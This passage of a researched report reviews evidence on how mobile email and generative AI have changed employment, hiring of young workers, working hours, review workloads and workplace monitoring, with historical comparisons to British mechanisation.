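Office technology has also changed the jobs of people it did not displace. Mobile email, on devices such as the BlackBerry, let professionals answer messages away from their desks. "The Autonomy Paradox" (2013), by Melissa Mazmanian, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates, draws on interviews with professionals who used these devices. The professionals valued being able to leave the office, choose when to respond and have the peace of mind that nothing urgent was waiting. But they ended up working almost everywhere and all the time, and found it harder to disconnect.

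The change came from what colleagues and clients learned to expect. A lawyer who answers a client at ten at night so that she can collect her children at five gains some flexibility. Once all the lawyers in the firm do the same, clients expect an answer at ten, and a lawyer who switches off her phone looks unreliable. The lawyers' separate decisions to reply created a norm that none of them chose or could change alone.

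The professionals mostly saw their constant use of email as a sign of their independence and didn't blame their employers for it, whereas mill hands knew that their employers set their hours. The evidence is limited, since these were well-paid people in demanding jobs who probably worked long hours already, and interviews can't be used to measure how many hours the devices added. The study explains how a tool that saves time for one user can lengthen the working day for a group, but not how common this is.

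### Conditions that went with smaller losses

Workers lost less when other employers were hiring. In the American cities hit hardest early in the Depression, young women's employment did fall after telephone exchanges were automated, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Swedish workers in declining occupations also lost the most during the recessions that began in the early 1990s and in 2008.

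The new jobs also had to be open to the people who had lost the old ones. Replacement work for young women was scarcer in American cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, because the factories there mostly hired men. British handloom weavers had faced the reverse problem. Displaced workers were also easier to absorb when their trade was small. In 1920 about one American in 800 worked as an operator for a telephone company, whereas around 1770 about one person in twelve in Britain was a hand spinner. Offices and restaurants could absorb the operators far more easily than the mills could absorb the spinners.

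Gradual change gave people time to move. In the strictest Swedish comparison, workers in declining occupations had no measurable earnings loss for the first five to ten years. Edin and colleagues note that mass layoffs, which put many people out of work in the same place at once, generally cost workers more than the decline of an occupation does.

The role of unions and government policy is less certain. In Germany, robots displaced factory workers mainly in regions where unions were weak. Elected works councils can accept exceptions to agreed pay in exchange for avoiding mass layoffs, so some workers may have kept their jobs by accepting lower wages. But regions with strong unions also differ in other ways, and Dauth and colleagues don't present the comparison as proof that unions caused the difference.

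Swedish unions have generally accepted new machines and relied on the state to help displaced workers find jobs, and there is some evidence that Swedish retraining raises earnings. This may partly explain the modest losses, but it is probably not the main reason, because Edin and colleagues found similarly modest, though less precisely estimated, average losses in the United States, where workers get much less help.

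## What artificial intelligence has done to employees so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the evidence on generative AI covers only about a tenth of a working life. The chatbots of 2023 answered questions and drafted text, while the strongest models of late 2026 are agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore understate AI's current effects on employees.

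### Jobs in the autumn of 2026

The American economy as a whole is still adding jobs. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000.

Two research groups cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 per cent, than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They also warn that AI may not explain all of it, because interest rates rose and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing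 supports this caution, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then.

Productivity figures also suggest that AI is displacing workers, but they have a similar weakness. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an analysis of the three industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Their productivity growth rose from 2.2 per cent a year to 5.0 per cent after 2022. Replacing workers with AI would produce this pattern, but so would cutting surplus staff after a hiring boom, because output per worker rises whenever headcount falls faster than output.

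Few workers report losing a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. The first figure represents roughly 40 people, so it could easily be off by a percentage point. Workers may also not know why their employer cut their job, and the figure leaves out people who failed to get a job because of AI.

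A hiring slowdown should affect recent graduates first. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this effect in official survey data up to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment that summer was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Unemployment data can miss some of the harm, though, because a graduate who hoped to become a junior analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed.

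### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records, which show people's occupations, give the strongest evidence of harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how much a language model could help with their tasks.

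Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent.

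The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in AI-exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The group aged 22 to 25 turns over every four years as its members grow older, so it shrinks quickly when employers hire fewer people, even if they dismiss nobody. California may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates there.

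Employment changes also varied with how people used AI. The AI company Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether users hand over a whole task or ask for help with one. In jobs where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. In jobs where people mostly asked for help, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. The task model would predict this pattern if AI displaces workers in the first kind of job and raises their productivity in the second.

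Base pay followed much the same trend in occupations exposed to AI as in others, for both younger and older workers. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers may also find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary.

Three findings in the same paper weaken the case that AI caused the gap:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.
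- The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then shrank back. By November 2022, however, they had returned to their position of 2018–19, and they have since fallen some 17 points below it.
- A national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 percentage points in the survey and 13 in the ADP data, and the survey figure was not statistically different from zero.

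The last of these is the most serious. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the typical American firm and exclude new businesses, which may be hiring some of the young people that established firms turn away. However, the survey comparison ends in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since then.

Other countries show parts of the same pattern. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms, and contract terminations also fell.

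*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses job advertisements and employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of companies that had not. A branch in Poland may get AI because its head office in Germany chose it, so adoption is less likely to reflect conditions in Poland. The junior share of the workforce fell in the adopting companies' branches, mainly because those branches employed more senior people, so a falling junior share can overstate how many junior jobs disappear.

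### How Danish records can show almost no effect

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, office clerks, accountants and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours to see whether chatbot users had fared differently from similar workers who did not use chatbots.

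By December 2024, the average effect of chatbots on earnings, hours and hourly pay was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at about the same rates as other workplaces.

Denmark nevertheless had the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard reproduced it, then found that it was no larger at workplaces that had taken up AI. An example with invented figures shows how both results can hold at once:

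| Young workers employed | At firms using AI | At other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations, before | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed occupations, after | 89 | 89 |
| Other occupations, before | 100 | 100 |
| Other occupations, after | 110 | 110 |

Comparing occupations shows a gap of 19 per cent, but comparing firms shows none. The occupational comparison includes the effect of anything that hurt exposed occupations, whether or not it was AI. The firm comparison captures only AI's effects on the firms that use it and misses anything that affected all firms alike.

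The combination has at least three possible explanations. The cause may be something other than AI, such as the end of the pandemic boom in office hiring. AI may also have affected firms that had not formally adopted it. Managers may have held back from hiring because they expected better tools soon, and about 40 per cent of workers at Danish workplaces with no AI policy had used chatbots at work. Finally, the effects may have come after the Danish records stop in December 2024, before agents were widely used.

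The Danish evidence makes it unlikely that chatbots had displaced many workers by 2024 at the firms that used them. It can't rule out slower hiring across whole occupations, or effects of the more capable systems that followed. The American data are newer and cover far more people, but they don't record which firms use AI. The studies find that people already in work had lost little on average, but they differ over whether AI caused the shortage of openings for newcomers.

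Some Danish users did gain. Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, often to jobs in computer support or clerical work, which don't require a formal qualification. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. The chatbots may not have caused these changes, since people who try new tools early may be more likely to change jobs anyway.

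### Where the saved time goes

In Denmark, the time workers saved by using AI mostly did not become rest. Eighty-five per cent of users said they put it into other tasks, and their recorded hours stayed the same. However, recorded hours can miss work that salaried staff do at home in the evening.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that decided in advance how its engineers should use the time AI saved. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

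| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |

Developers' output doubled in the tenth month. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain, and did more of their work outside normal hours. The time they saved therefore did not become leisure. By the end, AI had written about nine in ten of the pull requests.

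The order by itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI increased output by 46 per cent. The rest of the increase coincided with company-wide changes that they could not separate from AI, such as new models that reached everyone in the same month. Heavy users gained most, but this may be because productive developers used the tools more.

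The extra work fell on reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The company later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which suggests that quality had not collapsed. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and wanted the experiment to work, so He and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit for other firms.

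Workers can also lengthen their days without being told to. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company of 200 people and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye and her co-author Aruna Ranganathan found that employees worked faster, took on tasks that others would previously have done, and worked on several things at once. They sent instructions to AI tools at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that people felt excited while using the tools but busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

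Ye expects employers to start treating the extra effort as normal, much as clients came to expect after-hours replies once professionals had mobile email. The study covers one enthusiastic company and did not measure hours, so it shows how work can intensify but not by how much. Its findings are consistent with the developers' records, and none of the three studies found that employees ended up with more rest.

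### Health, satisfaction and control

An earlier kind of AI had milder effects. In "Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers" (2025), Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella followed German employees through annual surveys from 2000 to 2020 and compared people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no meaningful damage to mental health or to satisfaction with work and life. Physical health improved a little, mostly among workers without a degree, probably because their jobs became less physically demanding. Weekly hours fell slightly, with no loss of income.

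The result depends partly on the measure of exposure. When the measure was workers' own reports of their AI use, heavier users were slightly less satisfied with life and work. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, and the AI of those years sorted, predicted and recognised images. German workers have stronger job protection than Americans. The study is good evidence that AI need not make work worse, but weak evidence about how AI affects a programmer or copywriter in 2026.

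Control over work is changing, though few studies have measured how. Some employers now require employees to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made it a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. The tools also keep logs, which at the company with the doubling target recorded each developer's monthly spending on AI and the number of lines the AI wrote. An employer with such logs can check how people work as well as what they produce, which few managers of office staff could do before. The logs add to the algorithmic management already common in European firms, and to the strain that researchers associate with it.

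By contrast, Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported more benefits from using them, including greater job satisfaction, than users whose employers did not. Workers who are encouraged to use a tool can decide when it is useful, while those ordered to meet a target have less choice. The Danish workers were describing how they felt about the tool in 2024, though, and employers that encourage experiments may already have had more satisfied employees.

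### AI and the British machines

AI has spread much faster than the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Britain took about thirty years to go from the first successful power loom to 100,000 of them, while around half of American workers were using generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. An office worker needs only an account to use AI, whereas a mill owner had to put up a building and install an engine to run power looms. However, the effects on employment so far are much smaller than the adoption figures might suggest.

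Rapid change is dangerous for employees because retirement shrinks a trade only slowly. The software company doubled its output per developer in ten months. If its customers had wanted no more software, it would have needed only half as many developers, and retirement could not have removed the rest in that time. Instead, the company wrote three times as much code. Whether other firms can do the same depends on how much more people will buy when a service gets cheaper. Even enormous growth in sales may not save the jobs of people who did the work by hand, as British spinning shows.

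AI can also affect a larger share of the workforce than Britain's mechanising industries employed, which was still only about one worker in seven in 1851. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure ratings the payroll study uses, estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 per cent. These estimates measure how much work models could speed up and do not predict which jobs will disappear. They also predate agents that can complete a whole assignment.

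Employees now have protections that handloom weavers lacked, including votes, legal unions, unemployment benefits and some public retraining. Most of these help people who already have a job or have just lost one. Young workers, who have the clearest losses in the payroll data, are among the least protected. A 22-year-old who can't get hired has no employer to bargain with and, in the United States, has usually worked too little to claim unemployment benefits.

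In salaried jobs exposed to AI, hiring has slowed but pay has held steady, whereas handloom weavers mostly kept their work while their pay collapsed. Freelancers are closer to the weavers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent, but translators can't easily move into that work.

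New tasks are appearing sooner than they did in Britain, where they became widespread only after about 1850. In Denmark, about 8 per cent of chatbot users without encouragement from their employer had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 per cent of those whose employer had a policy. The tasks included checking AI's output, fitting the tools into existing work and writing rules for their use. These new tasks have not raised pay so far.

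New tasks may not last, either. Reviewing AI-written code is the kind of work that people were supposed to gain, but at the software company automated review overtook human review within months of the order. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people do new tasks better than machines, at least at first. With AI, that advantage may disappear before workers benefit from it.

In "Building Pro-Worker AI" (February 2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that technology reliably helps workers when it creates new tasks that need human expertise. Tools that automate work, or that let beginners match experts, can lower the value of skills people already have. They think firms and AI developers put too much effort into automation, and they want governments to push both towards tools that extend what workers can do.

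In a more hopeful 2024 essay, Autor argued that AI, used well, could let people without elite qualifications do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other professionals, much as nurse practitioners already do some of physicians' work. That would raise pay in the middle of the labour market. The Danish workers who moved into better-paid occupations are early evidence for his view, but in late 2024 there were too few of them to change average earnings.

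The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment. He objects that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment seldom explain what the economy would do with all the extra output. He expects many new opportunities, but also a long series of sudden changes to particular occupations, spread over years and probably decades, with falling wages and costly moves for the workers affected. Someone who started work in 2026 could face several of these changes before retiring.
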